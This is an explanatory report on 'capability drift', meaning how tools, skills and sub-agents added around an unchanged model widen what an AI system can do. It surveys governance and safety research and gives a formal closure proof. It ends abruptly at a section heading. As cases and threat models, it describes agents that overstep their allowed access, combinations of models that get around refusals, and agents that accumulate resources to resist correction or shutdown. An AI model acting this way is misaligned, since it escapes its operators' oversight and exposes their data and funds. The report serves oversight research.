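# Capability Drift in Composed AI Systems: Defining and Assessing Risk from Added and Combined Tools

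## Composed AI systems and what capability drift means

Capability drift occurs when adding or combining parts around an unchanged model enables an AI system to do more than its evaluators assessed. The term is not standard. Some writers use it for other things, and others describe roughly the same idea under different names, mostly in preprints and blog posts from 2026.

### The parts of a composed system

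A large language model by itself turns text into text. If someone asks it to file an expense claim, it can list the steps, but the person has to carry them out. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), Granados describes the user as the model's hands.

Suppose a small company sets up an office assistant using a model, a folder of company documents, and a tool that opens files in the folder. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the loop behind every tool call in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of how such systems handle permissions. The surrounding software gives the model a description of each tool. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request. The software, not the model, executes the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This software,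 which also manages prompts, memory and retries, is called the scaffold, or harness.

With only the file tool, the assistant can summarise a contract or find last year's budget. Some months later, the company adds a web tool that fetches pages and submits forms. The assistant can now check a supplier's prices. It can also read a confidential contract and paste it into a form on an outside website, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. Later, the company lets the assistant delegate work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own instructions and, in this case, its own login to the accounting system. The assistant can now trigger a payment by sending the sub-agent a message, although the model hasn't changed since the company started using it.

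The whole arrangement is a composed system, and each separately added part (the web tool, the document folder, the sub-agent) is a component. The system's reach is everything it can do with its current components, including by combining them. The leak through the web form is within the reach of the assistant with both tools, but someone inspecting either tool alone would not find it. A composition rule states what capabilities make possible together, such as "reading private files and posting to the web together yield sending private files out." The closure of a starting set of capabilities is the set you get by applying all the rules until nothing new appears. In the formal treatment of *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), the closure has to be computed from scratch whenever a tool is added or removed.

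### How components get in, and who adds them

A common way to attach tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, and the application fetches it and shows the tool descriptions to the model. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits. Download counts are weak evidence of how many systems are running or what permissions they have. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

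The list of tools can change while the system runs. "A server's catalog is not fixed", according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a documentation page for Python developers. In the page's sample code, a note-keeping server starts with two tools, one for editing notes and one called `enable_search`. When the model calls `enable_search`, the server registers a search tool and sends a notice that the list has changed. An application that receives the notice fetches the list again and finds the search tool on it, so a single call by the model has added to the tools it can call. Under the specification of July 2026, an application receives these notices only if it has subscribed to them, the server does not store notices for an application that was offline, and applications may keep a cached copy of the list for a stated time. An operator's copy of the list can therefore be out of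 date.

Unlike a tool, a skill is an installable folder of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent to do a kind of task. According to the home page of the Agent Skills open standard, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and then follows them, running the bundled code where needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF forms that includes a script the model can run without loading it into its context. A component can therefore take effect even though the model has not read its contents. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct the model to leak data, and advises users to audit skills from less trusted sources.

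Code execution is the least restrictive way to connect the components of an AI system. An agent that can write and run programs doesn't need a ready-made tool for every job, because it can write its own functions. If it also has network access, its tool list is a poor guide to what it can do.

Components can be added by the operator, the organisation that configures the system and selects its tools, or by users. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the public registry for the agent software OpenClaw, offers skills that users can install with one command, and they load in the next session. At least one skill in the registry, ClawHub's *skill installer*, lets an agent search for and install other skills when the user asks.

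Some agents also extend themselves. The developer's page for Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* advertises software that creates skills from experience and "gets more capable the longer it runs", though this is a sales claim, not a measurement. Security Boulevard's *8 Self-Evolving Skills Hermes Agent Writes on Its Own* (2026), a trade-press article that draws on the developer's documentation, reports that any complex task of five or more tool calls triggers the agent to write a skill without a human author. Anthropic has also said it hopes to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. All such additions to a system in use are dynamic extension, whoever makes them.

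### What a system can do, may do and tends to do

Much of the confusion about drift comes from conflating a system's capabilities, permissions and behaviour, which can change separately. With a mail tool, the office assistant can write to every customer, but the operator's policy determines whether it may. How often it writes to customers unprompted is a matter of behaviour, and could change from one week to the next even if the tool and the policy stay the same.

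Research on agent security makes these distinctions in different terms. Surapani and colleagues distinguish whether an endpoint is reachable from whether a particular call to it is permitted. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a preprint on certificates for agents, points out that the model processes both tool descriptions and user messages as sequences of tokens, but the tools determine which actions are possible, while the conversation determines which of those actions the agent chooses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework, defines capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute over its tools and resources. It recommends analysing capabilities rather than individual tools because many different tools make the same kind of action possible.

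What a system can do and what it is allowed to do are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If a rule against posting documents to outside websites exists only in a policy manual or in the assistant's prompt, the assistant can still post them. If a firewall blocks the traffic, the assistant cannot post them while the firewall stays up. *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026) distinguishes three quantities where most authors use two: what the components could in principle reach, what remains exercisable under the controls actually in force, and what policy allows. A login is hard to classify because it is a permission in the accounting system but also gives the assistant a new ability. This report therefore defines a capability as something a system can bring about *under stated conditions*, whether or not anyone allows it. Those conditions must include the controls.

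### Rival uses of "drift"

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a January blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses "capability drift" to refer to learning in the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Developers today train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. People then use the same model that evaluators tested, so the evaluation stays valid until the next release. Continual learning would remove the freeze. The post describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and shows only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. Over six months, it learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it gains much more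 knowledge of exploitation than the evaluators found, though nobody intended this.

The same process could weaken CodeBot's refusals, because users who push back usually have a legitimate purpose and the updates reward helpfulness. It could also make a model more cautious whenever a conversation resembles a test. An evaluation of a model that keeps learning has what the post calls a "half-life", and so do the documents that depend on it, such as the model card (a developer's published description of a model's abilities and limits). Constant testing does not easily solve this, because the model also learns from the tests. The post suggests instead that regulators could limit how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation past that limit. They could also require logs of what the model learned and have evaluators state how long their results hold.

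All of this depends on continual learning at scale, which the post concedes has not arrived for frontier models. The post also sets aside memory and document retrieval. If a retrieved document does harm, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

But the argument about expiry applies whenever the system people use differs from the one evaluators tested, even if the model's weights are unchanged. If an office assistant is evaluated in January and gains a web tool in March, the evaluation may no longer hold for the assistant, although it stays valid for the model until the next model update. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that agentic systems drift through changes in memory, tools and users as well as in the model, so an assessment should record the tool configuration and a validity horizon (a date or condition after which the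 result no longer counts) next to the model version. The Oxford post's contrast on repair favours composed systems, because an operator can uninstall a tool, provided that somebody knows it is there.

Campbell starts from approval, whereas the Oxford post starts from evaluation. He uses *composition drift* for any departure of an agent's running components from the terms of its approval, and he lists six places where it can happen: tools, authorities, data sources, policies, delegation to other agents, and the infrastructure the agent connects to. His narrower term, *compositional drift*, applies when every change has passed review but the combination still yields a capability outside what policy allows. In his example, an agent obtains permission to create a temporary data store, then read access to a second, sensitive source, then the right to delegate to a child agent. Each grant is reasonable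 on its own, but together they let the agent copy the sensitive source into a store that outlives its purpose and hand the child agent a credential for it.

Campbell acknowledges that many changes can accumulate harmlessly while the agent's reach stays within policy, and he gives a formal test for distinguishing this case from the dangerous one. He also acknowledges that no record would show some kinds of drift, because the components appear only at runtime. His preprint has not been peer reviewed and contains no experiment. It shows that the problem is possible by constructing a scenario in which it occurs.

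Zhou's *silent capability escalation* comes closest to the office assistant example. An agent certified to generate code and run unit tests acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid because they attest to its identity, not its tools. Zhou treats this mainly as something an attacker might exploit, while Campbell's central case has no attacker. Zhou also calls the underlying problem "capability drift", but the Oxford post, which appeared within about three months of Zhou's work, uses the phrase for changes to the model and excludes retrieval. The two uses don't overlap, because in Zhou's example the model stays the same while its tools change.

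The remaining uses concern conduct. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark and studies agents that exceed the data, tools, scope or time a request allows. They do this without an attacker's involvement, because the extra access looks useful. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also uses access it had from the start to query private customer histories and search a manager's mailbox.

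*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines agent drift as a progressive worsening of behaviour, decisions and coordination over long use, as when an agent that routes work to others begins to favour some of them for no good reason. Across 847 simulated workflows, the paper reports task success of 87.3 per cent for stable systems and 50.6 per cent for drifting ones. This difference is a projection from the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has observed it in a deployed system. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) defines a related problem, goal drift, as an agent's tendency to stray from its original objective.

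| Term | Source | What changes | What happens to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability drift | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The model's weights, through learning in use | Grows in the CodeBot example; forgetting could shrink it |
| Composition drift | Campbell | The running components, compared with the approved ones | Grows, shrinks or stays the same |
| Compositional drift | Campbell | The joint effect of individually approved changes | Grows past what policy allows |
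| Silent capability escalation | Zhou | The tools, while the credentials stay valid | Grows |
| Authorization drift | Cao and colleagues | Conduct: the agent oversteps its limits with tools it already has | Stays the same |
| Agent drift | Rath | Quality and consistency of behaviour over long use | Stays the same in principle, though less of it works reliably |

Some papers use "drift" to mean only a loss of capability. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, "environmental drift" means that an unchanged skill stops working because the services and data formats around it have changed. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) reports "loss-only drift" in an agent that rewrites itself. One version won 19 of its 20 games. Later versions lost abilities that version had, gained no new ones and won no games, even though the score used to guide the rewriting kept rising for part of that time.

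The same paper describes two skills that interfere with each other. Each moves the cursor to its own target and clicks. If the second runs straight after the first, its opening click lands on whatever is under the cursor on the newly opened page and navigates away, which undoes the first skill's work. So adding a component can reduce what a system achieves in practice. This is compatible with Campbell's assumption that additions never reduce potential reach, because the first skill still works when it runs alone. Gains in capability matter more for risk than losses do, though a loss can be dangerous when the part that stops working is a safeguard.

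### A working definition

From here on, capability drift means that a composed system's reach grows beyond what an assessment covered because components were added or combined in new ways, while the model stays the same. The baseline is the recorded set of components and the reach that the assessment covered.

Drift depends on whether a tool's effects were assessed, not on whether the tool was approved. A tool that management approved can still produce drift if nobody examined it alongside the others. If the assessors had already considered the effects of an unapproved tool, adding it is not drift, although installing it is still a breach of authority. The definition also does not require an attacker, a bad motive or any harm. Most drift in an office assistant would presumably make the assistant more useful, which is why companies add the tools.

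If assessors examine the assistant in January, when it has only the file tool, adding the web tool in March is a clear case of drift. The system can now send documents out of the company, which the January assessment did not cover. The sub-agent is a less obvious case. Assessors might have examined the file-reading assistant and a separate payments agent, and passed both. If the company then lets the assistant delegate to the payments agent, text in a document can influence a payment. This is also drift because the components are newly combined, even though no tool has been added.

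Retraining a model does not count as capability drift. If the developer releases a new version and the assistant becomes better at finding security holes, the change may be larger than anything a tool would add, but the model itself is different, and evaluators already routinely test new versions. CodeBot falls outside the definition for the same reason. Heavier use of a known tool does not count either. An assistant that used to open ten files a day and now opens a thousand may be a serious problem for the company, and so may the email-drafting agent that searches a mailbox it always had access to, but neither can reach anything it couldn't reach before.

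It is not always as clear as these cases suggest whether a system has gained a capability. When Hermes Agent writes a skill after finishing a task, it has just done the task without the skill, so the system could already do it. But the written skill may make an occasional, lucky success reliable, and an assessor in January might not have seen the system succeed even once. Assessment results depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the most a system can do. If the baseline assessment involved little elicitation, almost any later result will look like growth.

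Memory is another borderline case. Zhou treats memories as context and excludes them from an agent's capability set, but a password stored in memory opens the same account as one the operator grants. Under the working definition, a stored password counts as a component if it makes a new action possible, while an ordinary record of past conversations usually doesn't count.

This growth is unbounded only in the sense that nobody has set a limit in advance. The assessors in January cannot know which tools will be added to the assistant by December, or which skills it will have written for itself. On any given day, its capabilities are still limited by its finite list of components, its model's ability, its budget, and the controls the operator enforces. Some additions also make little difference. For example, a second calendar tool adds almost nothing to an assistant that already has one.

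## How the risk of a composed system differs from the risk of a single model

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, do most of their safety testing before release, and they test the model itself. They check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, then add safeguards and decide whether to release it.

### Gains that do not come from the model

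*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this approach, which it calls model-level governance, is becoming less effective. The approach rests on the assumption that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. That was reasonable while larger training runs accounted for most progress, but it becomes less so as more progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on advances in the base model.

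Inference gain comes from spending more computing power while the model works on a problem, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Goemans and colleagues report that a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, performed about as well as larger reasoning models once researchers had it repeatedly combine its own attempts. Developers can put safeguards on the models they host, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If extra computing power narrows the capability gap between open-weight and hosted models, safeguards on hosted models provide less protection.

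Systems gain comes from what people build around the model: tools, elaborate prompts, multi-agent scaffolds, and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. The paper's main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. The paper acknowledges that most systems built on frontier models don't add capabilities like this. But the few that do are cheap to build compared with a training run, and others can copy a working recipe once someone publishes it. The paper also predicts that elaborate scaffolds will add more as models improve, even though simple tools add less.

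Asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as classified lists of software vulnerabilities, unpublished data on pathogens, or specialised hardware. Few actors hold such assets, and outsiders can hardly estimate how much the assets would add to a system's capabilities.

Capability drift covers most systems gain and asset gain, because tools, scaffolds and data sources are all components. It excludes fine-tuning, which changes the model. It includes inference gain only when that gain comes from a new scaffold, because longer reasoning alone adds no component.

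Goemans and colleagues are mostly concerned with how hard a problem an AI system can solve. But an office assistant can leak a confidential contract by pasting it into a web form, which any model that can fill in a form could do. The leak is possible because somebody connected the assistant to both the document folder and the web. A new component can therefore add competence, meaning that the system succeeds at tasks it used to fail, or access, meaning that it can reach things it could not reach before. Much of the disagreement about drift seems to arise because some people are thinking of competence and others of access.

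### How model-level governance fails

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways model-level governance can deteriorate. In an elicitation failure, the developer's tests miss capabilities that people later elicit from the model. In a mitigation failure, the developer finds a dangerous capability but cannot suppress or contain it. Overhang cost is the expected harm from a capability that the tests missed, and it can rise even if the tests get no worse.

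All three can happen to the office assistant. If the evaluators never tested the model with both a web tool and private files, they have no result for the combination. If they did test it and foresaw the leak, the developer still could not train the model to refuse web forms, because customers need it to fill them in. Once the assistant can trigger payments, anything the evaluators overlooked may cost the company more. The paper concentrates on elicitation failure and makes the fairly modest claim that testing before deployment may become inefficient as the only safeguard.

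One objection the paper answers is that the base model still limits what a composed system can do. Big Sleep and the best-known agent frameworks all used models at or near the frontier, so whoever controls the model still controls most of the risk. The paper accepts much of this, but argues that cheap improvements give ordinary users more capable systems, so more people can do dangerous things even if the best systems get no better. It argues that other forms of governance should complement model-level governance, not replace it.

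The other objection is that the alternatives are premature. Rules for whole organisations can become box-ticking, there are too many downstream systems to supervise, and monitoring by cloud providers is constrained by privacy law. Goemans and colleagues argue that waiting until model-level governance has visibly failed would leave nothing to replace it, though they don't claim their proposals are ready.

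The reply about the base model changes the paper's argument more than its authors acknowledge. The claim that more people can do something differs from the claim that systems can do more than anyone tested, and only the second describes drift. The paper supports both claims with selected examples, and its first recommendation is that researchers measure non-model gains better. Most of the authors also work for a model developer, which would carry less of the burden if responsibility moved to the companies that build on its models. Readers should know about this affiliation, though it doesn't make the authors wrong.

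### Assessing a model and assessing a system

Two companies can run the same model at very different levels of risk. A model evaluation examines only the weights they share, while a system evaluation examines one company's setup. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 experts, reports a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. It still advises developers to choose the base model carefully. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* applies the same idea by assigning stricter controls to systems that can do more and lighter controls to the rest.

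The result of a model evaluation holds until the developer changes the model. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a preprint on how risk spreads between agents, explains why the same cannot be true of an agentic system. An organisation that uses an ordinary statistical model can register its inputs, outputs and validation status once. An agent chooses which outside systems to query while it works, and the services it depends on can change. Its inputs, outputs and validation status then become what the preprint calls "functions of runtime state". An assessment of the system can therefore become outdated even if the operator changes nothing.

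It is also harder to find someone who knows everything a composed system contains. The developer knows the model but not what customers attach to it. The operator knows which tools it installed, but may not know which skills its users have since added or what components another company's sub-agent uses. *Recursive Governance* points out that an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents that it did not configure and may not be aware of. Possibly nobody has a full list of the components in such a chain.

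More people can intervene in a composed system, though each controls less of it. A developer can retrain a hosted model or cut off a customer. An operator can remove a tool, cancel a login or require human approval for payments, and a tool's publisher can withdraw the tool. Goemans and colleagues think the provider of a system that is far more capable than its base model is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility, but they admit that finding such providers among so many is difficult. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, another Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulating the visible traffic between agents may be easier than aligning the hidden workings of one powerful model.

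Finally, a system isn't shown to be safe just because each of its parts passed assessment. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for institutions to govern economies of agents, describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the system they form. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the behaviour of interacting agents can't be predicted from the properties of each. That seems too strong as a general rule, since anyone who considers the file tool and the web tool together can predict the leak. The assessment fails in this case because nobody considered them together, a procedural problem that is much easier to fix than true unpredictability.

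### Whether drift is a risk category

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) treats growth of this kind as a distinct security problem, which it calls "agentic authority drift". A new tool that can write data, a broader login or a weaker approval rule changes what an agent can or may do, while the model, the code and the list of software dependencies all look the same. Ordinary software inventories miss this drift because an agent's authority is spread over prompts, tool registries, memory settings and deployment policy. The paper proposes a bill of materials for agents, a structured inventory of what an agent can access, remember and change. Its comparison tool compares successive versions of an agent and flags changes such as a new destructive tool or disabled logging.

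The strongest case for treating drift as a separate category is organisational. Drift has its own cause (a change in the components), its own evidence (the component lists from before and after), someone who can usually act (the operator) and a remedy (removing or restricting the component). If a company organises its safety work by type of harm, the cyber team looks for cyberattacks and the biology team looks for pathogens, and it may be nobody's job to notice that the list of tools has changed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, already gives agentic AI its own category, partly because an agent with the power to delete things may over-interpret an instruction. But that can happen without any change to the agent's tools, so the taxonomy is a precedent for a category that would include drift, but only a weak precedent for making drift its own category.

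A rival position holds that drift is not a harm in itself but a source of risk in existing categories. When the office assistant leaks a contract, the harm is a breach of confidentiality. When a new scaffold helps someone attack a power grid, the harm is a cyberattack. If a safety threshold bars any system from giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, it makes no difference whether the help came from the weights or from a database that someone connected later. Adding a category for drift alongside cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks would count the same harm twice and group calendar tools with malware. Goemans and colleagues seem to share this view, since they ask how non-model gains affect a system's ability to cross dangerous-capability thresholds and propose no new class of harm.

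Others could say that this is all a matter of elicitation, which good model testing already covers. Evaluators can measure a model's best performance with a browser, code execution, sub-agents and a generous budget, and most customers will attach something weaker. A tool also adds little if the model cannot plan how to use it, so the model's ability limits what any set of tools can achieve. On this view, the web tool in March is no surprise, because the developer tested the same model with better web tools before release. Goemans and colleagues supply much of the material for this position, although they don't hold it. They say that standard tools and prompts are now so common that using them doesn't change the safety assessment of the base model. They also say that developers are moving from asking what a model can do at all to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it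 in a given time. Evaluators can answer the second question with a finite set of tests, and repeat them when someone publishes a better scaffold.

The elicitation position works well for competence but badly for access, because no test of the model will reveal that a particular company's sub-agent has a login to the accounting system. Someone has to look at what the company connected. Testing the model as if it had access to everything would not replace that check, because almost any capable model can do damage with that much access. The result would no longer distinguish an assistant with a calendar from an assistant that can make payments.

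Evidence could settle much of this dispute. For competence, researchers could compare the best result a developer recorded for a model at release with the best result anyone obtained from the same weights a year later. Strong elicitation is enough if outsiders rarely exceeded the developer's safety margin, but not if they did so regularly. For access, assessors could try to predict which of several systems built on the same model can cause a given harm, once with the systems' component lists and once without. If the lists improve the predictions, they contain information that the model evaluation lacks.

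Whether to treat drift as a separate category or as a source of existing risks depends on which remedies would work. Suppose that investigators collected cases of drift that ended in data theft, fraud and misuse of biological tools. Drift is better treated as a source within the existing categories if each kind of case needed its own specialist control. But if one measure, such as reassessing a system whenever its components change, would have caught most of the cases, drift should have its own procedure and owner, even though the harms would stay in their existing categories. At present the harms seem to fit those categories well enough, but the work of noticing drift does not obviously belong to any of them.

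### A dangerous capability from cleared parts

Showing that drift can cause catastrophic harm, and not only lesser harms such as a leaked contract, requires separate arguments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes three narrow systems: one plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesises compounds. Together they could form an automated cycle that designs a compound, tests it and improves it, and so finds dangerous chemicals that none of the systems could have found separately. An evaluator who examined each system for its ability to design a weapon might reasonably clear all of them.

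The combining step has experimental support. The same report describes a 2024 study in which Jones and colleagues combined a frontier model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model. In one example, the frontier model wrote a script that opens a remote connection into a web application, and the weaker model solved a hacking task. Researchers have therefore observed that an adversary can get around safeguards by combining models that look safe separately. However, the adversary chose the combination in that experiment, and the resulting hacking task was far less serious than mass harm.

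The rest of the route has been argued for but not demonstrated. The report presents the chemical cycle as something that could arise, but someone would still have to obtain and handle the materials to make the designed substance, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. In biology, Goemans and colleagues similarly count screening by DNA synthesis companies among the defences that would still work if controls on AI systems failed. However, drift could weaken these barriers too if later components include ordering systems or laboratory equipment.

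### An agent that gains resources step by step

In the chemical example, a person or a company assembles the parts. An agent might also assemble a system itself, as each new tool, login or budget makes the next one easier to get. If the office assistant can trigger small payments, it could rent a server to finish a slow task, run a second agent on it, and buy that agent access to a paid data service. A manager who saw only one of these steps might well approve it.

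Some agents already write skills or install them from a registry, according to their developers. Tomašev and colleagues write that agents in a future market might buy complementary skills from one another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that agents work between human checkpoints, so a problem may persist over many steps before anyone detects it.

It is less clear why an agent would collect more than its task requires. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that gaining power or avoiding shutdown could be useful to a group of agents even if it doesn't help any single member. For instance, agents that come to rely on each other might try to keep the whole group running so that they can finish their work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, which is that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much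 money as possible. Drexler considers this case particularly difficult.

In the last step, the agent uses its resources to resist correction. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents that acquired outsized power could outcompete the rest of its market and use its gains to resist attempts to fix harmful behaviour. They suggest watching for groups that monopolise computing resources and agents that create new agents at an unusual rate. They offer no observed case and say their framework concerns future large-scale networks of agents, not today's.

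Capability drift explains how an agent *could* accumulate so much access through a series of individually reasonable grants. But resisting correction also requires a tendency to resist, which an agent with many tools may not have. The owner of each server, account or dataset can also refuse access. The concern is greater where automated systems approve requests, or where the person approving the tenth request has no record of the other nine.

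### General capability from many narrower agents

Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI would arrive as a single model, which its developer could test before release. If it arrived as a network of less capable agents, there might be no single thing to test.

Drexler worked out a version of this, which he called comprehensive AI services, before language models could do much. In his account, developers build narrow systems that each perform a task, combine them into broader ones, and increasingly automate development itself. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a request falls into a gap that no tile covers, a service that develops other services builds the missing one. A collection that can keep doing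 this over an indefinitely broad range of tasks amounts to general intelligence, although no single service in it is general. A skill registry together with an agent that writes new skills looks like a small and unreliable version of such a collection.

Drexler saw this largely as good news. He argued that a set of services with separate functions would be easier to understand than one self-improving agent, and would give people less reason to build such an agent. But he also warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people could use them to build dangerous agents on purpose. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by someone who had discussed the model with him several times, calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. Language models have since complicated his account, because a single model now performs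 many tasks for which Drexler expected separate systems.

Tomašev and colleagues call this idea the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report. It asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the coordinator writes the summary. They say the group can do financial analysis, which no member can do alone. They expect cost to push companies towards such groups, since a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared protocols such as MCP make the agents easy to connect. General capability might then accumulate slowly, or it might appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks among existing agents. In the second case, the individual agents would not have changed since their evaluators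 tested them.

The financial example demonstrates division of labour, but it doesn't show that the group can do more than the best individual, because a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and code execution could write the same report. The paper also relies on the uneven abilities of the models of its day, most of which could handle software tasks of under three hours. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, and combining models adds less as each one can do more alone. The argument about cost is harder to dismiss, because companies may keep connecting cheap specialist models even when one expensive model could do everything.

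*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses whether such a collective could also act as an agent. It defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that none of the parts shows separately, and distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Mound building is an emergent capability of a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be unable to build one. It would also be odd to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony helps predict what the colony will do. The report attributes goals only where they help with prediction, so it does not need to settle whether the colony wants anything. Its AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network that each filter content or increase engagement, and that together shift users' political views.

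The same report acknowledges that this is speculative. Researchers have observed emergent capabilities in simple systems, including a swarm of small robots that builds large structures without central coordination. But the report, published in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026, found no example of collective agency in advanced agents, such as those built on language models. Experiments with many capable agents are expensive, and sufficiently realistic test environments are hard to build. The available formal methods compare a description of the individual agents with a description of the group, but they require a lot of computation and have not yet proved useful in practice.

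Companies already connect agents with different tools, and such groups divide work. The later steps on this route are conjectures: that a network would become generally capable, that it would pursue harmful goals or serve someone who has them, and that nobody would notice in time. A catastrophe would require more than one of these conjectures to be true.

The worry about not noticing is the most closely related to drift. An office assistant has an operator who could keep a baseline, but an open network of agents from many companies has no single operator, and nobody would have recorded what it could do last year. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form in the traffic between agents. They accept that a patchwork AGI may not arrive at a clear moment, so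 monitors may need to watch how fast the group's abilities are growing as well as whether they have crossed a threshold.

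## Proofs that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In both the leaked contract and the chemical design cycle, assessors clear each part, and the harm becomes possible only when someone connects the parts. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a March 2026 preprint by Cosimo Spera, proves that this can happen when a harmful capability depends on two others at once. The central proof is correct and takes a few lines, but several of the other theorems are false, and one fails on the preprint's own example.

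### Capabilities, rules and closure

The model starts with a finite list of capabilities, which can be drawn as points. A composition rule has a set of preconditions and a set of results, and a system that has all the preconditions also gains the results. In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one point to another means that the first capability is enough for the second. A rule with several preconditions needs an arrow that starts from several points, and a collection of such arrows is called a directed hypergraph.

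The preprint's running example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities: interpreting the traveller's request and looking up the traveller's profile. To compute the closure, one applies the rules in passes until a pass adds no new capabilities. On the first pass, interpreting the request lets the agent search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. On the second, the two searches and the profile together let it compare prices. The third pass adds hotel booking, which needs only the price comparison, and flight booking, which needs both the price comparison and the visa check. The fourth adds an itinerary, travel insurance and local activities. The fifth adds a discounted package, which needs the flight, the hotel and the insurance. The agent then has twelve capabilities, and another pass would add none, so the calculation has reached a fixed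 point.

The calculation always stops, because the list is finite and every pass except the last adds something. It is also fast if the program keeps a count of each rule's missing preconditions, lowers the count whenever the agent gains one, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of at most *k* preconditions each, the running time grows roughly in proportion to *n* + *mk*, so a laptop could handle a very large system.

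Adding to a system's starting capabilities never shrinks its closure. This property, monotonicity, is partly an assumption about the world, because in the model a system never loses a capability. In practice, a new component can interfere with an old one, so the closure describes the most a system could do.

A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the same model into Datalog, a rule-based language for querying databases. Each composition rule becomes a statement such as "if the system has *a* and has *b*, then it has *c*". The translation works in both directions and preserves the closure. This is useful because database researchers already know how to update a result after a small change without repeating the whole calculation, and how to record which starting facts a result depends on. With such a record, an auditor who finds a forbidden capability in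 the closure can trace it to the components responsible.

The translation also shows that rules of this kind can't represent an addition that takes something away. The analyst therefore can't model a firewall as a component that removes a leak, and has to either delete the rules that the firewall blocks or account for the firewall separately.

### The three-capability proof

Suppose an assessor lists forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them, and the safe region is the collection of all safe sets. Assessors could rely on approving parts separately only if combining any two safe sets gave another safe set.

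A small example shows that combining safe systems can produce an unsafe one. It has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and a single rule that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield *f*. A system with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot use the rule, so its closure contains just that one capability and is safe. A system with both can use the rule, so its closure contains *f*. In the office assistant, *u*₁ would be reading confidential files, *u*₂ posting to the web, and *f* sending the files out of the company.

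Two safe parts cannot make an unsafe whole if every rule has only one precondition. Suppose the combined system can reach a forbidden capability. One rule produced it from a single earlier capability, another rule produced that one from a single capability before it, and so on back to one starting capability, which must have belonged to one of the two parts. That part could already reach the forbidden capability by itself, so it wasn't safe. When a rule has two preconditions, the chain branches, and the branches can end in different parts.

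The preprint's own explanation of this point is weaker. It relies on the fact that the closure of the combined system contains the closures of both parts. That is also true when rules have several preconditions, so it can't explain the difference.

Spera later goes too far in writing that safety is non-compositional in any system with joint rules, because a joint rule affects safety only if it lies on a route to something forbidden. The Paris agent has several joint rules, but if the only forbidden capability is deleting the customer database and no rule leads to it, safe sets of the agent's capabilities stay safe when combined.

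### Minimal unsafe sets and the cost of finding them

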